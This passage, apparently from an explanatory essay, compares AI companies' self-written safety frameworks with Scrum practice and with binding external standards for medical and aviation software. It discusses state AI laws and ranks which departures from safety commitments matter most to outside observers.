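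Strict rules can also favour companies that are already ahead. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during development and stronger security, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors, but that the protections might be necessary anyway. The $500 million revenue threshold shields small companies for now, but a new developer could train a dangerous model before it earns that much.

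Ball's argument works well for technical details such as test scores and margins, but less well for the basic duties around them. A better model doesn't make a deadline for reporting a break-in obsolete, nor the principle that someone other than the developer should check whether the developer met its own standard. Binding rules can also change. In California, a state agency must review the law every year and recommend updates.

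Congress could still replace the state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding them but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks. A broader AI bill, supported by companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, was still pending in Congress in November.

### When Scrum teams build dangerous products

The difference between Scrum and safety frameworks is partly due to the products they are applied to. If the five developers were writing software for an insulin pump instead of an appointment system, a skipped test could kill a patient. Even the appointment system could leak medical records, and the patients could not undo that. Nine of the ten companies in the German study worked on information systems, so the study provides little evidence about teams whose mistakes can kill people.

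Teams that build medical devices do use Scrum, and the American standards body AAMI has published guidance on using such methods, TIR45. But these teams must also meet standards they didn't write. IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, divides software into three classes by how badly a failure could hurt someone, and requires more careful work for the more dangerous classes. In aviation, DO-178C has five levels, and at the highest ones someone other than the author must carry out many of the checks. Regulators can keep a pump or an aircraft off the market if the manufacturer can't show that it did the required work.

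An insulin pump team uses Scrum to organise its work, while an outside standard sets the minimum for safety, so the team can skip its Retrospective without affecting the rules that protect patients. AI developers use their frameworks for both purposes, so when one drops a safeguard, often no outside rule still requires it. Laws in California, Illinois and Europe are beginning to provide such rules, but they are much less specific than the ones for pumps and aircraft.

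### Which departures matter most to outsiders

Someone who has time to investigate only a few departures should usually take them in this order:

1. *Missing protections against harm that nobody can repair.* This includes releasing a model with dangerous abilities before its safeguards work, and weak security around the weights, because a developer can't recall a stolen model.
2. *Weaker controls on internal tests.* The public can't see these tests or choose to avoid them, and the Hugging Face attack began in one.
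3. *Less information for people who could raise the alarm.* Unreported incidents and less independent reviewers may harm nobody directly, but they let other failures last longer.
4. *Retreats that other companies can use as a reason for their own.* One company's weaker safeguard matters more if its competitors' frameworks allow them to match it.
5. *Late paperwork and unclear job titles.* These are easy to notice but often do little damage.

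Which departures matter most can change with the circumstances. A test that finishes three days late matters little if the model stays inside the company, but the delay is serious if customers have been using the model since the first day.
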